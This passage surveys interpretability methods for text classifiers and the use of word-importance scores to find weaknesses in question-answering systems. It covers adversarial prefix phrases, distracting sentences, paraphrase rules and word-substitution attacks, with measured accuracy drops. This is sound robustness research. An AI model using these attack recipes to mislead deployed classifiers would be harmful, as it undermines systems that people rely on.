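The accuracies limit how often the list and the LSTM can agree. Yelp reviews have only two labels, so the list and the LSTM disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. The LSTM errs on 4.7% of the reviews and the best list on 13.5%. They disagree on 8.8% if the list is wrong wherever the LSTM is, and on 18.2% if their errors never coincide, so they agree on between 82% and 91%. The same calculation for the Stanford sentences and the forget-gate list gives a range from 64% to 89%, which is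 too wide to show whether the list describes the LSTM well.

Accuracy could also be high for reasons unrelated to the LSTM. "Worst customer service ever" signals a bad review whether or not a network has learned it, and a method that extracted phrases directly from the labelled reviews would probably have found it too. Murdoch and Szlam quote an earlier result of 82.6% for naive Bayes on the Stanford sentences, which is better than any of their lists. The comparison between the three kinds of scores is more informative, because the lists were made by nearly the same procedure and differed mainly in the scores. The lists built from the LSTM's factors did better than those built from gradients, which suggests that the factors carry more useful information.

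A phrase list loses the context around a phrase. Murdoch and Szlam print five sentences that the LSTM classified correctly and the list did not. One begins "This is a great subject for a movie, but Hollywood has squandered the opportunity". The list stopped at "is a great" and returned positive. In two others, it matched "happy ending" and "witty dialogue", although one critic found the ending implausible and the other thought the dialogue badly handled. It also matched "mess" in "The film is just a big, gorgeous, mind-blowing, breath-taking mess" and returned negative.

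The rule list loses information in two ways. First, averaging a phrase's score over all its occurrences removes the context, so "is a great" has the same score before "but" as anywhere else. Second, the list stops at the first match, so it can't weigh one phrase against another. The LSTM multiplies the factors of all the words, so "gorgeous" and "breath-taking" can outweigh "mess". A list that multiplied the scores of all its matching phrases would presumably have avoided some of the errors caused by stopping at the first match, but it would have been harder to follow.

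### Trigger phrases

A less formal way to find rules is to look at the scores for a few inputs and note which words stand out. Sundararajan and colleagues did this in 2017 with the question classifier mentioned earlier, which predicts whether the answer to a question about a table is a number, a date, a yes or no, or some other text. Programs for this task traditionally used handwritten rules based on trigger phrases, such as "when" at the start of a question. The researchers wanted to know whether a trained network could supply new rules of this kind.

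They trained a network with detectors that slide along the words, as described in the first section, and used integrated gradients to score the words in its questions. Most of the high-scoring phrases were already in use, such as "how many" for a number. The useful new phrase "total number" came from a question about points scored, and the faulty "charles" came from "did charles oakley play more minutes than robert parish?", for which the network correctly predicted a yes/no answer.

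Nobody would write a rule that questions about people called Charles need a yes or no answer, and the name presumably occurred in several yes-or-no questions in the training data. But the example doesn't show how much the network depended on the name, because "did" at the start of the question is a good reason for the same prediction. Asking "when did charles oakley retire?" would have been a fair counterfactual test, since a network that relied heavily on the name might still predict yes or no. Sundararajan and colleagues report no such test and don't say how often any of the triggers worked. Trigger words like these were soon used to break question answering models, but as rules they remained suggestions drawn from single questions.

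They also acknowledge that their scores don't show how input words interact or what logic the network follows. Any rule based on more than one word requires this information.

### Rules with several conditions

Sushil, Šuster and Daelemans (2018), in *Rule induction for global explanation of trained models*, tried to capture such interactions. Their network sorted posts from four of the 20 Newsgroups forums (space, medicine, electronics and cryptography), using 30,346 word features without regard to word order. Headers and signatures, which had misled earlier classifiers, were absent from the data. The method has four steps:

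1. For each post, calculate the gradient of the predicted class's output with respect to every word feature, and multiply it by the feature's value.
2. Keep only the sign. A word gets 1 if it pushes towards the predicted class, −1 if it pushes away from it, and 0 if it is absent or has no effect.
3. Keep the 1,000 most important words.
4. Give these signs to RIPPER-k, a program that learns if-then rules, and have it predict the network's answers.

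RIPPER-k adds conditions to a rule one at a time, choosing those that best separate the class from the rest. It then removes conditions as long as this doesn't make the rule less accurate on a separate part of the data. Afterwards it sets aside the posts the rule covers and starts on the next rule.

One rule classifies a post as being about electronics if "used" has the value 1 and eight other words are absent: "people", "key", "don", "use", "edu", "medication", "concept" and "did". The absence of "medication" helps rule out medicine, and the absence of "key" presumably helps rule out cryptography. It is harder to see why "use" and "did" matter. A single word was often enough to classify a post as being about space.

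Sushil and colleagues measured how well the rules matched the network's answers, which they call fidelity. Murdoch and Szlam had not measured this. Averaged over the four classes, the rules predicted the network's answers with an F1 of 0.80, a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.69. When a rule assigned a post to a class, the network nearly always did too, but the rules missed about three in ten of the posts that the network assigned to a class. The F1 was 0.90 for space and 0.75 for electronics and cryptography, the two classes whose rules often needed several words.

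The figure of 0.80 somewhat overstates the method's typical performance. The rule learner was unstable, so Sushil and colleagues ran it with 50 random seeds and many settings, and kept the rules that scored best. The standard deviation of the scores was 10% to 18%, depending on the class. They argue that the best run is the right choice because they want to describe one network and don't plan to use the rules elsewhere.

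A larger problem is that the rules can't replace the network. A condition such as "used = 1" means that the word occurs in the post and that the network's gradient for it is positive, so someone has to run the network before applying the rule. The signs are also relative to the class the network predicted, so they already contain some information about the answer the rules are supposed to predict. Sushil and colleagues acknowledge that the transformed inputs encode something about the network. It is unclear how much this helped the rules, because Sushil and colleagues don't compare them with rules learned from the plain words.

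### Anchors

A phrase list and a set of induced rules both try to describe a whole model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who had developed LIME two years earlier, thought in *Anchors* (2018) that this was too ambitious for text, and that a simple imitation of a complex model could mislead people about where the imitation applied. They also saw a weakness in LIME. It gave "not" a positive weight in a sentence that contained "not bad", and a reader could easily conclude that the model treats "not" as praise in other sentences too.

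An anchor is a rule for one prediction that also states where it applies. It consists of a few words from the text that are enough to keep the model's prediction the same. For "This movie is not bad", the anchor is "not" and "bad", because the model nearly always predicts a positive review when these two words stay and the others change. The program finds anchors by changing the text and checking the output, much as LIME does, and doesn't need importance scores.

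The definitions use a collection D of variations on the original text x. To produce them, the program replaces words with random words of the same part of speech, favouring words with similar meanings. For a rule A and a model f,

precision(A) = the share of variations containing A's words for which f gives the same answer as for x

coverage(A) = the share of all variations that contain A's words

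A rule counts as an anchor if its precision is at least 0.95. Among the anchors it finds, the program chooses the one with the highest coverage. A very long rule can qualify trivially, since the complete text is always an anchor for itself, but such a rule applies to almost no other text.

The program starts with an empty rule and adds one word at a time. It can't test every variation, so it estimates each candidate's precision from a sample and spends most of its runs on the candidates that are hardest to tell apart. It keeps the ten best candidates at each stage and accepts a rule only when its precision is high enough at a 95% confidence level.

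The first section's two words of praise, "brilliant" and "superb", illustrate what an anchor adds. If either word is enough for a positive verdict and a review contains both, each word alone is an anchor with a precision of 1, but the program would report only one. Integrated gradients gave both words 0 for the function that is 1 when exactly one of them is present. No single word is an anchor for that function, because the output depends on whether the other word is present, so the rule has to name both. Anchors can therefore express an interaction that a list of scores doesn't show, but they don't divide credit between the words.

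Ribeiro and colleagues found a fault in a system that answers questions about images. For a picture of a dog, it correctly answered "dog" when asked what animal was featured. The anchor was the word "What". The system also answered "dog" when asked what floor was featured.

They then asked 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course to predict another such system's answers. The students saw either an anchor or LIME scores for one question about an image, then went through 20 new questions, choosing "I don't know" if they weren't very confident. The table gives the results for the two images.

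| | Predictions that were right | Questions people were willing to predict |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 61.5% and 68.4% | 39.8% and 30.8% |
| LIME | 57.5% and 76.3% | 71.5% and 54.2% |
| Anchor | 93.0% and 98.9% | 31.9% and 27.3% |

People with anchors made fewer predictions, but nearly all were right. Multiplying the two columns shows that, on the first image, they correctly predicted the answers to roughly 30% of all questions, compared with 41% for people with LIME, but were wrong on only about 2%, compared with 30%. For someone looking for faults, a false belief about the model is probably worse than not knowing what it will do.

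An anchor's precision is measured on variations of one text that keep "not" and "bad" in place, so it guarantees less than it seems to. Ribeiro and colleagues tell readers to expect a positive prediction whenever a sentence contains both words, but so does the negative sentence "The plot is not clever and the acting is bad". For models that predict incomes, rearrests and loan defaults from tables, they measured precision on new, real cases and found that it ranged from 93% to almost 100%, but they report no such check for text.

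They also point out that predictions near the border between two classes need long anchors with low coverage, and that two anchors with different answers can apply to the same input. For one person whose predicted chance of a high income was 57%, the anchor had nine conditions. A reader can learn little from this anchor except that the prediction is fragile.

### Checking claims about scores in general

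Most people who use word scores look at a few heat maps and form an impression, such as "the model recognises positive words and ignores words like *for*", without writing a rule. Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022), in *ExSum*, compare this to declaring a model accurate after seeing it get one answer right. Their method turns such an impression into a rule that can be tested.

An ExSum rule has two parts. One part determines which words the rule applies to, for instance all words above a certain level of positivity. The other predicts a range in which their importance scores will fall. Zhou and colleagues use three measures to judge a rule:

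- Coverage is the share of all words in the data to which the rule applies.
- Validity is the share of those words whose scores do fall in the predicted range.
- Sharpness is high if the range is narrow, in the sense that few words' scores would fall in it by chance. A range that contains the scores of 30% of all words has a sharpness of about 70%.

Validity and sharpness pull in opposite directions, since anyone can make a rule valid by predicting a score between −1 and 1.

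Their worked example uses a sentence about a film with a shaky plot and a script that is "still memorable for some great one-liners". They trained a version of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, to recognise positive and negative sentences, then scored the words with SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's method for estimating Shapley values. "Memorable" scored 0.48, "great" 0.37, "for" −0.02 and "shaky" −0.39, which looks sensible. A reader might naturally conclude that words at least as positive as "memorable" score at least 0.48. The data includes sentiment ratings for individual words, so the researchers could check this on every word that positive, 1.6% of the total.

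| Predicted score for very positive words | Validity | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.48 to 1 | 3.1% | 99.8% |
| −0.01 to 1 | 90.4% | 28.6% |

The conclusion is almost always false. To make it true for very positive words 90% of the time, the range has to begin at −0.01, and about 71% of all words score in that range anyway (a sharpness of 28.6%). The impression about words like "for" is better but still unreliable, because only 64% of such common function words score between −0.05 and 0.05.

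Looking at more sentences helped less than one might hope. Zhou and colleagues simulated a user who examines 1, 10 or 30 sentences and generalises from them, and tested the resulting rules on 1,910 others. They tried rules based on an expectation (positive words should have above-average scores), rules based on the range of scores seen, and a separate rule for each word seen. With ten sentences, only one of the rules for positive words and function words had a validity above 80%, a function-word rule based on the range of scores in randomly chosen sentences.

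The rules based on expectations did badly because the expectations were wrong. Separate rules for every word did best, but 30 sentences produced more than 500 rules, and similar words had very different ranges. Even then, the rules covered less than 60% of the words in the test sentences. Selecting sentences with the procedure used to choose posts for the LIME experiments generally lowered validity, because it tends to select varied texts with many different important words, which leaves common words underrepresented.

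Zhou and colleagues took about three hours to write nine rules that covered every word, using 300 sentences and software that adjusts the ranges. The rules were valid 89.4% of the time on the test sentences, compared with roughly 74% for chance predictions of the same width. They call this understanding crude, but it includes patterns that casual inspection would probably miss. Strongly negative adjectives had more predictable scores than positive words. Function words sometimes mattered more than emotional ones, and their scores tended to be slightly positive. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a bias against bad grammar, since SHAP hides words and so creates ungrammatical sentences.

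An ExSum rule can also relate words to each other. The researchers wrote eleven rules, using LIME scores, for a BERT model that decides whether two questions mean the same thing. If a word such as a noun or verb appeared once in each question, they expected its two scores to be similar. When the model judged the questions to be different, the two scores differed by at most 0.07 in about 90% of cases. When it judged them to be the same, the margin had to be widened to 0.18. A computer-generated alternative with a range for each of more than 2,000 words was less valid (84% against 90%) and didn't cover every word.

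ExSum rules predict scores, whereas the phrase lists, Sushil's rules and anchors predict the model's answers. An ExSum rule can therefore be perfectly valid even if the scoring method is unfaithful to the model. The slightly positive scores of function words may be an example, since they show how the model reacts to sentences with missing words, which it seldom receives in normal use.

### Grouping texts by their scores

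ExSum requires someone to think of a rule before testing it. Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2023), in *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience*, used the word scores to suggest what to look for. They represented each text by its five highest-scoring words and their scores, then grouped the texts with a standard clustering program. Texts for which the model relied on the same words are grouped together, even if they have little else in common.

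They tried this on 2,500 film reviews that a BERT model had classified as negative. In four of the five groups, the top words included "terrible", "boring" and "worst". In the fifth, which contained 5% of the reviews, the top terms were "10", "4", "3", "/" and "2". These reviews contained ratings like "3 / 10", so the model could classify them from the rating alone. The researchers then searched the whole dataset for such ratings and found them in at least 12% of reviews.

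The group was 98% pure and contained half of the 245 reviews with ratings. Most of the others had no more than one digit among their top five words, which suggests the model relied less on the rating in those reviews. When the researchers grouped the reviews by how strongly each word was associated with the predicted class, without using the model's scores, no group had more than 12% of reviews with ratings. A "3" occurs in both good and bad reviews, so it is only weakly associated with either.

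Ebert and colleagues scored words by the length of the gradient, the type of score that had produced Murdoch and Szlam's worst lists. A length has no sign, so it can't show which class a word makes more likely, but it is enough for grouping texts that the model has already classified. Integrated gradients did poorly at this task. The ranking of methods evidently depends on the model and on what the scores are used for, as Jacovi and Goldberg had warned.

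The same researchers also ran counterfactual tests on a model that detects toxic comments on Wikipedia. They averaged each word's scores over all toxic training comments and took the ten words with the highest averages. Inserting one of these words at a random place in a harmless comment raised the predicted probability of toxicity by 41 percentage points on average. Ten words chosen for their statistical association with toxic comments raised it by 31 points, and words from a published list of terms for social groups, such as "gay", raised it by 6. Hiding the words in toxic comments lowered the probability by an average of 34, 22 and 12 points, respectively.

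This is much better evidence than a heat map that the model relies on the words. That reliance isn't necessarily a fault, because adding an insult to a harmless comment may make it harmful. Individual errors were more revealing. The model called the comment "fine with me . ck" toxic, with "ck" as the highest-scoring word. The training comments with the most similar scores contained swear words that people had split up to get past filters. The researchers could explain 22 of 28 puzzling errors this way, but they could explain 20 with the statistical associations alone, and they say the difference may not be significant.

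Grouping by top words can find only patterns that depend on which words appear. It ignores word order, word position and text length, so it would not have exposed the inference models that confused "the doctor paid the actor" with "the doctor was paid by the actor".

More recently, researchers have also looked for rules in the parts of a model instead of in its word scores. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) studies attention layers, which combine information from different words in BERT and in current language models. Fairly simple rules came reasonably close to describing some features of these layers, but no concise description worked for others. Even when a short rule fits, it describes only one feature, and a language model's answer depends on a great many.

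## Finding weaknesses in question answering systems, from 2018

Trigger words such as "total number" and "charles" came from single questions, so nobody knew how many of a network's answers depended on them. In 2018, Mudrakarta and colleagues measured this dependence in three systems, which answered questions about images, tables and passages of text. They scored each question's words with integrated gradients, using an empty question as the baseline. In all three systems, some words a person would consider essential, often nouns, scored near zero. In the image and table systems, generic words such as "how", "many" and "at" often scored high.

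These scores lead to two predictions. If nouns have little influence on the answer, a system should often give the same answer after they are replaced or deleted, a tendency known as overstability. And if generic words have a lot of influence, adding a phrase full of them should change the answer, even if the phrase doesn't change the question's meaning.

### Questions about images

The image system picked its answer from the 3,000 most common answers in its training data. It answered 61.1% of the validation questions correctly, compared with 66.7% for the best system at the time. Mudrakarta and colleagues looked for the words it relied on by counting how often each word was among the top scorers in its question. They left out questions for which the system gave the same answer as it did to an empty question, because integrated gradients provide little information in those cases.

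Their overstability test deletes every word that isn't near the top of this list. They varied the number of words kept from none to all 5,305 and measured the accuracy each time. With only "color" left, the system retained more than half of its accuracy.

Most of the accuracy that remained when only "color" was kept didn't come from the word. With no words, the system still kept 44.3% of its original accuracy, answering about 27% of the questions correctly from the image alone. Keeping only "color" leaves every question without that word empty, so the word can have helped only with questions about colour. Based on the reported figures, it added at least about 3.5 percentage points.

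The 27% is the more telling result, and obtaining it doesn't require word scores. The system lost more than half of its accuracy without the removed words, so we can't conclude that it ignored the wording of complete questions. The next words on the list were "many", "what", "is", "there" and "how". Mudrakarta and colleagues suspect that words like these determine the type of answer, such as a number or a colour, and that the system then picks a likely answer of that type for the image.

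They also replaced the subject of each question with a noun that consistently scored low, such as "childhood" or "copyrights". Of the questions the system had answered correctly, 75.6% still got the same answer. This agrees with the low scores, but many of the new questions, like the one about speaking bricks, can't have had a right answer. They also didn't compare these nouns with high-scoring ones, so it is unclear how many answers those would have changed.

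To test the other prediction, the researchers wrote short phrases and put them in front of every question. Three phrases contained generic words with high importance scores. Three control phrases served the same conversational purpose but contained words with low importance scores.

| Phrase added before the question | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 61.1% |
| "what is the answer to" | 31.7% |
| "in not many words" | 32.5% |
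| "in not a lot of words" | 35.5% |
| These three combined | 19.0% |
| "answer this" (control) | 55.7% |
| "tell me" (control) | 51.3% |
| "answer this for me" (control) | 49.8% |
| The three controls combined | 46.9% |

The combined figures presumably count a question as correct only if the system answers it correctly with each of the three phrases. That would explain why 19% is lower than the 27% for an empty question. Individually, the high-scoring phrases left accuracy only 5 to 8 points higher than with no question.

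None of the phrases changes the question's meaning, so a reliable system would have stayed at 61.1% accuracy. The controls lowered the combined accuracy by 14 points, which shows that almost any unfamiliar opening confused this system. The high-scoring phrases lowered it by 42 points. They were longer on average, but length can't explain the whole gap, because "in not many words" and "answer this for me" have four words each and differ by 17 points.

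So the controls show that the choice of words mattered, but not that the scores were needed to choose them. "What", "how" and "many" are also very common in questions about images, and a tester might have written the same phrases just by counting words in the training data. Controls made of common words with low scores would have distinguished the effect of high scores from the effect of frequency.

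Systems that answer questions about images are now language models that also accept pictures. Shah, Balaji and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Sensitivity of Vision Language Models in Visual Question Answering*, added unnecessary details to 1,000 questions, such as the shape of an object or where a person was standing. They paid workers to check that people still gave equivalent answers. On questions with a yes/no or numerical answer, the accuracy of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell in 17 of 18 comparisons, but never by more than about 13%. Newer models have since replaced all three.

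Models can also still do well on such tests without using everything in the input. Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, gradually blurred the images in twelve benchmarks. A substantial share of the answers from three models never changed, and the benchmarks still scored them as correct. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) describes a test that gives a model the question without the image, to measure how well it can do from the phrasing alone. The 2018 test did the reverse, leaving the question empty to measure how well a model could do from the image alone.

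### Questions about tables

The table system, Neural Programmer, answered questions about Wikipedia tables by writing a small program. Each program was a sequence of four operations, and the system chose a column for each operation. One such program finds the lowest value in the "score" column and prints the name next to it. The system learned from questions and final answers, without seeing any correct programs. It answered 33.5% of the questions correctly, the best result for a system trained this way.

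Each answer came from a program, so Mudrakarta and colleagues could score how much each word mattered to each choice of operation. When asked "which nation earned the most gold medals?", the system excluded the last row of the table and then took the first remaining row. The answer was correct only because the table listed the nations from most gold medals to fewest.

With an empty question, the system would have chosen "max", which finds the highest value, instead of "first". The word "gold" scored 0.98 in favour of "first", and the match between the question and the column names added another 1.96. "Most", which should indicate a maximum, scored −0.62 against "first", too little to change the choice.

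The researchers then listed the words that most often triggered each operation. Some made sense, such as "largest" for "max" and "before" for "prev", the operation that moves up a row. But "not" triggered "next", "last" and "min", while "many" triggered "prev". In "what ethnicity is at the top?", the word "at" triggered "next", and without it the system gave a wrong answer.

The overstability test gave a similar result to the one for images. The system kept more than half of its accuracy with only the words "many", "number", "after" and "total", and a marker for words that also appear in the table. However, it still received separate information about which columns matched the question.

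Mudrakarta and colleagues also recorded the program that the system chose for each table when the question was empty. Of the 320 tables, 109 got the same program, which finds a maximum and prints the entry. For another 68, the program first excluded the last row. Using integrated gradients, the researchers traced this choice to column names such as "gold", "silver", "bronze" and "total". Medal tables often end with a row of totals, so excluding the last row is often right, but the system did so because of the column names and could not detect whether the table had a row of totals.

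When the system received a question, 36.9% of its operations were the same as in its program for the empty question. The researchers take this as evidence that it relied heavily on the table. But some of the matches must have another explanation, since the operation the system would pick from the table alone will sometimes be the one the question requires.

They used the trigger words to write four phrases, which they added before or after each question.

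| Added phrase | Accuracy when placed before | Accuracy when placed after |
|---|---|---|
| "in not a lot of words" | 20.6% | 10.0% |
| "if its all the same" | 21.8% | 18.7% |
| "in not many words" | 15.6% | 11.2% |
| "one way or another" | 23.5% | 20.0% |
| "please answer" (control) | 32.3% | 30.7% |
| "do you know" (control) | 31.2% | 29.5% |

The four phrases combined lowered accuracy from 33.5% to 3.3%, and the two controls combined lowered it to 27.1%. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because four phrases have more chances to cause an error than two. A fairer comparison uses only the first two phrases in the table, which together lowered accuracy to 5.6%, still far below the 27.1% for the two controls.

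The scores were more useful here than for images. Most people could guess that "many" suggests a number, but few would guess that "not" and "same" make a program move to the next row. Trying out phrases could also have revealed such words, but the scores greatly narrowed the search.

The two remaining tests relied less on the scores. In one, the researchers deleted words such as "the", "at" and "in" from questions the system had answered correctly. Accuracy fell from 33.5% to 28.5%, a loss of about one correct answer in seven. The high score for "at" prompted this test, but the researchers compiled the list of words by hand and didn't delete other words for comparison. The result matters in practice because people often leave such words out when they type a search.

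In the other test, the system answered the same questions about tables whose layouts earlier researchers had altered, for example by reordering the rows. Accuracy fell to 23%. The idea for this test came from reading the programs. A program that takes the first row to find the most medals, for instance, seems to depend on the order of the rows. Mudrakarta and colleagues suggest training on altered tables, which had improved another system's accuracy by 7%.

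Row order still affects current language models, which receive a table as a string of text. Dong, Chen and colleagues (*The Power of Order*, 2026) found that randomly shuffling rows and columns sometimes makes these models give a wrong or inconsistent answer. The researchers excluded questions that refer to the order, such as those about the first row, so the shuffling should not have changed any correct answer.

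Dong and colleagues use gradients to find the most damaging order for a table's rows and columns. A table with eight rows and eight columns has about 1.6 billion possible arrangements, too many to try. Their program therefore allows a row to be partly in one position and partly in another. It adjusts these fractions step by step to make the correct answer less probable, then rounds them to get a real arrangement. These arrangements lowered the performance of a wide range of models. The method doesn't score words, and doing so wouldn't help much because every arrangement contains the same words.

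### Sentences added to passages

The third system answered questions by picking out a few words from a passage. Robin Jia and Percy Liang had shown in 2017 that such systems are easily distracted. They took a sentence that would answer the question and replaced its names, nouns and adjectives so that it was about something else. After crowd workers checked the grammar, they added the sentence to the passage. The correct answer stayed the same, but the systems often took a wrong answer from the new sentence.

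Mudrakarta and colleagues thought that the word scores could explain why some of these sentences worked and others didn't. If the system relies on a certain noun in the question, a sentence without that noun shouldn't distract it. They looked at 1,000 added sentences, of which 508 fooled the system and 492 did not. Sentences that lacked a high-scoring noun or adjective from the question failed in 63% of cases, and the rest failed in 40%. (These figures imply about 400 sentences of the first kind and 600 of the second.)

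This is a sizeable difference, but it doesn't show that the scores were responsible. A sentence that shares more words with the question is more distracting for any system that matches words, whatever those words' scores. The study didn't compare these results with cases where a low-scoring noun or adjective was missing.

The paper also gives five examples of sentences that fooled the system only after the researchers restored a high-scoring word. For the question "Who was Count of Melfi", the sentence "Jeff Dean was the mayor of Bracco" had no effect, but "Jeff Dean was the mayor of Melfi" fooled the system. In three of the five cases, however, the researchers also moved the sentence from the end of the passage to the beginning, so the restored word may not be the only cause.

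Ye, Nair and Durrett (2021), in *Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals*, tested such predictions more strictly. They used 276 questions, each with several distracting sentences, and a newer system based on RoBERTa. For each question, they tried to predict whether any of the sentences would fool the system, using only its behaviour on the original passage. They assumed that it was less likely to be fooled if the names and numbers in the question had high importance scores.

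| Basis of the prediction | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Always the more common outcome | 52.1% |
| The system's confidence in its answer | 58.3% |
| Integrated gradients | 61.6% |
| SHAP | 65.9% |
| LIME | 67.7% |
| Scores for pairs of words | 70.0% |

Integrated gradients, the method used in 2018, beat the system's own confidence, which requires no explanation, by only 3.3 points, or about nine questions. LIME was more helpful. The best method, which Ye and colleagues developed, scores the attention links between pairs of words, and they argue that this suits the task of relating a question to a passage. All the figures are slightly inflated because the researchers chose each method's cut-off on the same questions they used to test it.

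They also found a case in which high scores wrongly suggested that a system was comparing two words. The system correctly answered "yes" when asked whether two films were both documentaries, and integrated gradients gave high scores to the word "documentary" in both descriptions. But the answer was still "yes" when Ye and colleagues changed one or both of these words to "romance". Changing the order of the paragraphs often did change the system's answers, which none of the scoring methods could have predicted.

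### Questions from blind people

Crowd workers who could see the pictures wrote the questions in the 2018 image test. In *Exploring Weaknesses of VQA Models through Attribution Driven Insights*, Halbe (2020) repeated the test with VizWiz, a collection of photos that blind people took and asked questions about. Their questions are more conversational, and many are unanswerable because the photo doesn't show what the person is asking about. Halbe tested both the 2018 system, retrained on VizWiz, and Pythia, which had won a VizWiz competition.

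VizWiz was too small to give reliable scores for generic words, so Halbe calculated them on a larger set of ordinary questions, using a third system. The highest-scoring generic words were again "what", "many", "is", "this" and "how". A question about the colour of a piece of fruit got the answer "1" when "in not many words" was added to the front.

The strongest phrase for Pythia, "in not many words what is the answer to", lowered its accuracy from 53% to 38.2%, close to the 35.4% it achieved with empty questions. The strongest phrase for the other system lowered its accuracy from 48.8% to 38.4%, almost exactly its accuracy with empty questions.

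These numbers don't show how the kind of error changed. Pythia called 58% of the original questions unanswerable, and 97% of the questions with the strongest phrase. Its accuracy couldn't fall much further because that answer was correct for the many questions that really were unanswerable. For a blind person, a system that nearly always refuses to answer is useless, but less dangerous than one that confidently misreads a medicine label.

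The study is a weaker test of word scores than its predecessor because it has no low-scoring control phrases. It uses "answer this for me", one of the controls from 2018, as an attack. That phrase lowered Pythia's accuracy by 6.7 points, and "in not many words" lowered it by 10.7. Some of the loss in accuracy therefore probably came from adding any phrase.

Halbe found much less overstability than there had been in 2018. When Halbe changed a question's meaning by replacing some of its words with low-scoring ones, the systems usually switched to "unanswerable". Pythia also gave that answer to over 90% of absurd questions, such as one about a country's flag when there was no flag in the photo. Training on questions that people couldn't answer had evidently taught it to refuse, which the 2018 system hadn't learned to do.

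### Rewordings that should make no difference

Word scores can miss some weaknesses because they cover only the words in the input. A system may answer "What color is the tray?" correctly but fail when someone writes "colour", and no score for a word in the original question would reveal this. This fault is the opposite of overstability, since the system changes its answer when it should keep it.

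Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, look for such faults without using scores or any other information from inside the model. Their program translates a sentence into Portuguese and French and back into English, which produces paraphrases, and keeps those that change the model's answer. To judge whether a paraphrase x′ means the same as the original x, it calculates

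S(x, x′) = min(1, P(x′ | x) / P(x | x))

P(x′ | x) is the probability that the translation programs turn x into x′. When a sentence has many good paraphrases, each one has a low probability because the total probability is split among them. Dividing by P(x | x), the probability of getting the original sentence back, makes the results comparable between sentences.

The program turns each successful paraphrase into several possible search-and-replace rules. Some contain only the words that changed, some include a neighbouring word, and some use a part of speech in place of a word, as in "replace *What* with *Which* before a noun". The program discards rules that often change the meaning. From the rest, it repeatedly picks the rule that adds the most new errors, which keeps the list short and avoids redundant rules. A person then reviews the list and keeps only the rules that preserve the meaning.

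| Type of input | Replacement | Correct answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about passages | "?" with "??" | 3% |
| Questions about images | "What" with "Which" before a noun | 3.9% |
| Questions about images | "color" with "colour" | 2.2% |
| Film reviews | "is" with "was" | 4% |
| Film reviews | "movie" with "film" | 2% |

These rules are easier to act on than a heat map because each one gives a specific change and how often it causes an error. Some of the errors also have a clear cause. For example, the image system's training data had no questions that began with "Which".

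To test whether people could do as well on their own, Ribeiro and colleagues recruited 26 students, graduates and professors who had taken a graduate course in machine learning or language processing. Each wrote up to ten rules, using software that immediately showed how many errors a rule caused. The participants then reviewed 20 of the program's rules and could keep up to ten.

| | Images | Film reviews |
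|---|---|---|
| Correct answers overturned by the experts' own rules | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Correct answers overturned by the program's rules they accepted | 14.2% | 10.9% |
| Minutes spent writing rules | 16.9 | 12.9 |
| Minutes spent reviewing rules | 10.1 | 5.4 |

The program found far more errors in less of the experts' time. It still needed the experts, though, because on average they accepted only 8.7 of its 20 rules for images. They rejected, for example, replacing "on" with "in", which can change the meaning of a question about what is on a table. The film rules were easier to review, and the experts accepted an average of 17.3 of 20.

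Ribeiro and colleagues also repaired the models. They applied the rules that at least 20 of the experts had accepted to the training data, then retrained the models on the original and altered examples together. On sentences altered by the same rules, the error rate fell from 12.6% to 1.4% for images and from 12.6% to 3.4% for film reviews. Accuracy on ordinary data hardly changed. Because the test used only these rules, it doesn't show whether the models also became less sensitive to other rewordings.

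### Choosing words by score or at random

None of these studies compared words chosen by score with words chosen at random. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, made this comparison for a common type of attack on text classifiers. The attack replaces one word at a time with a similar word until the classifier makes a mistake or no words are left. It usually starts with the word that a form of occlusion ranks as most important. The researchers also ran it with the words in random order, keeping everything else the same. The table shows how often the attack succeeded against BERT.

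| Texts | Source of the replacement words | Most important words first | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | HowNet, a database of word meanings | 92.3% | 72.3% |
| Yelp reviews | WordNet, a dictionary of related words | 55.3% | 53.9% |
| Film reviews | HowNet | 53.6% | 48.8% |
| Film reviews | Words with similar vectors | 17.8% | 17.6% |

The advantage of using the scores ranges from almost nothing to 20 points, depending mostly on which replacements the attack may use. The order in which words are replaced makes little difference when few replacements are allowed, because most words can't be replaced. Starting with the important words helps when many are allowed, presumably because the altered text has to stay similar to the original, and changing unimportant words uses up some of the permitted difference.

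Ordering words by a poor importance score can be less effective than ordering them at random. On inference data, with replacements from HowNet, ordering the words by the length of the gradient gave a success rate of 68.4%, compared with 82.6% for random order and 85.1% for occlusion.

These success rates depend on the replacements being harmless. Chen and Besenk (2026) examined this problem more closely in *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*. Metamorphic testing means giving a program two related inputs and checking that the outputs are related in the expected way, so the tester doesn't need to know the correct output. For example, a tester might expect a film review classifier to give the same verdict when a word of praise is replaced with a slightly milder one.

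Chen and Besenk tested four fairly small models, from DistilBERT with 66 million weights to two versions of Qwen2.5 with 500 million. The models classified film reviews, news stories and issue reports from GitHub, a site for software developers. The tests weakened or removed an important word (ablation) or added a distracting one (injection). In some tests, a language model rewrote the text, such as by changing "superb" to "good", and in others a program deleted or inserted the word.

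Two automatic filters then removed invalid edits. The first used an inference model to check that the original and edited texts implied each other. The second used GPT-2 to check that the edit hadn't made the text much less natural. Chen and Besenk call a changed prediction a verified failure if the edit passed both filters.

Their headline result is that explanation-guided testing finds 2.30 times as many verified failures as simpler methods. That figure compares a language model's rewrites, which produced a verified failure in 3.70% of cases, with three kinds of simple edits, which averaged 1.61%. Most of the gain therefore comes from the rewriting. Measuring what the word scores contributed requires comparing rewriting with and without them.

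| Rewriting by a language model | Words chosen by occlusion | Words chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | 4.63% | 3.91% |
| Injection | 2.76% | 2.67% |

For ablation, occlusion raised the rate by 0.72 percentage points, or about 18%, a statistically reliable difference, but the difference for injection was not reliable. The two random rates average 3.29%, which is 2.04 times the rate for simple edits, so a tester who used the language model and ignored the scores would have achieved most of the increase to 2.30 times that rate.

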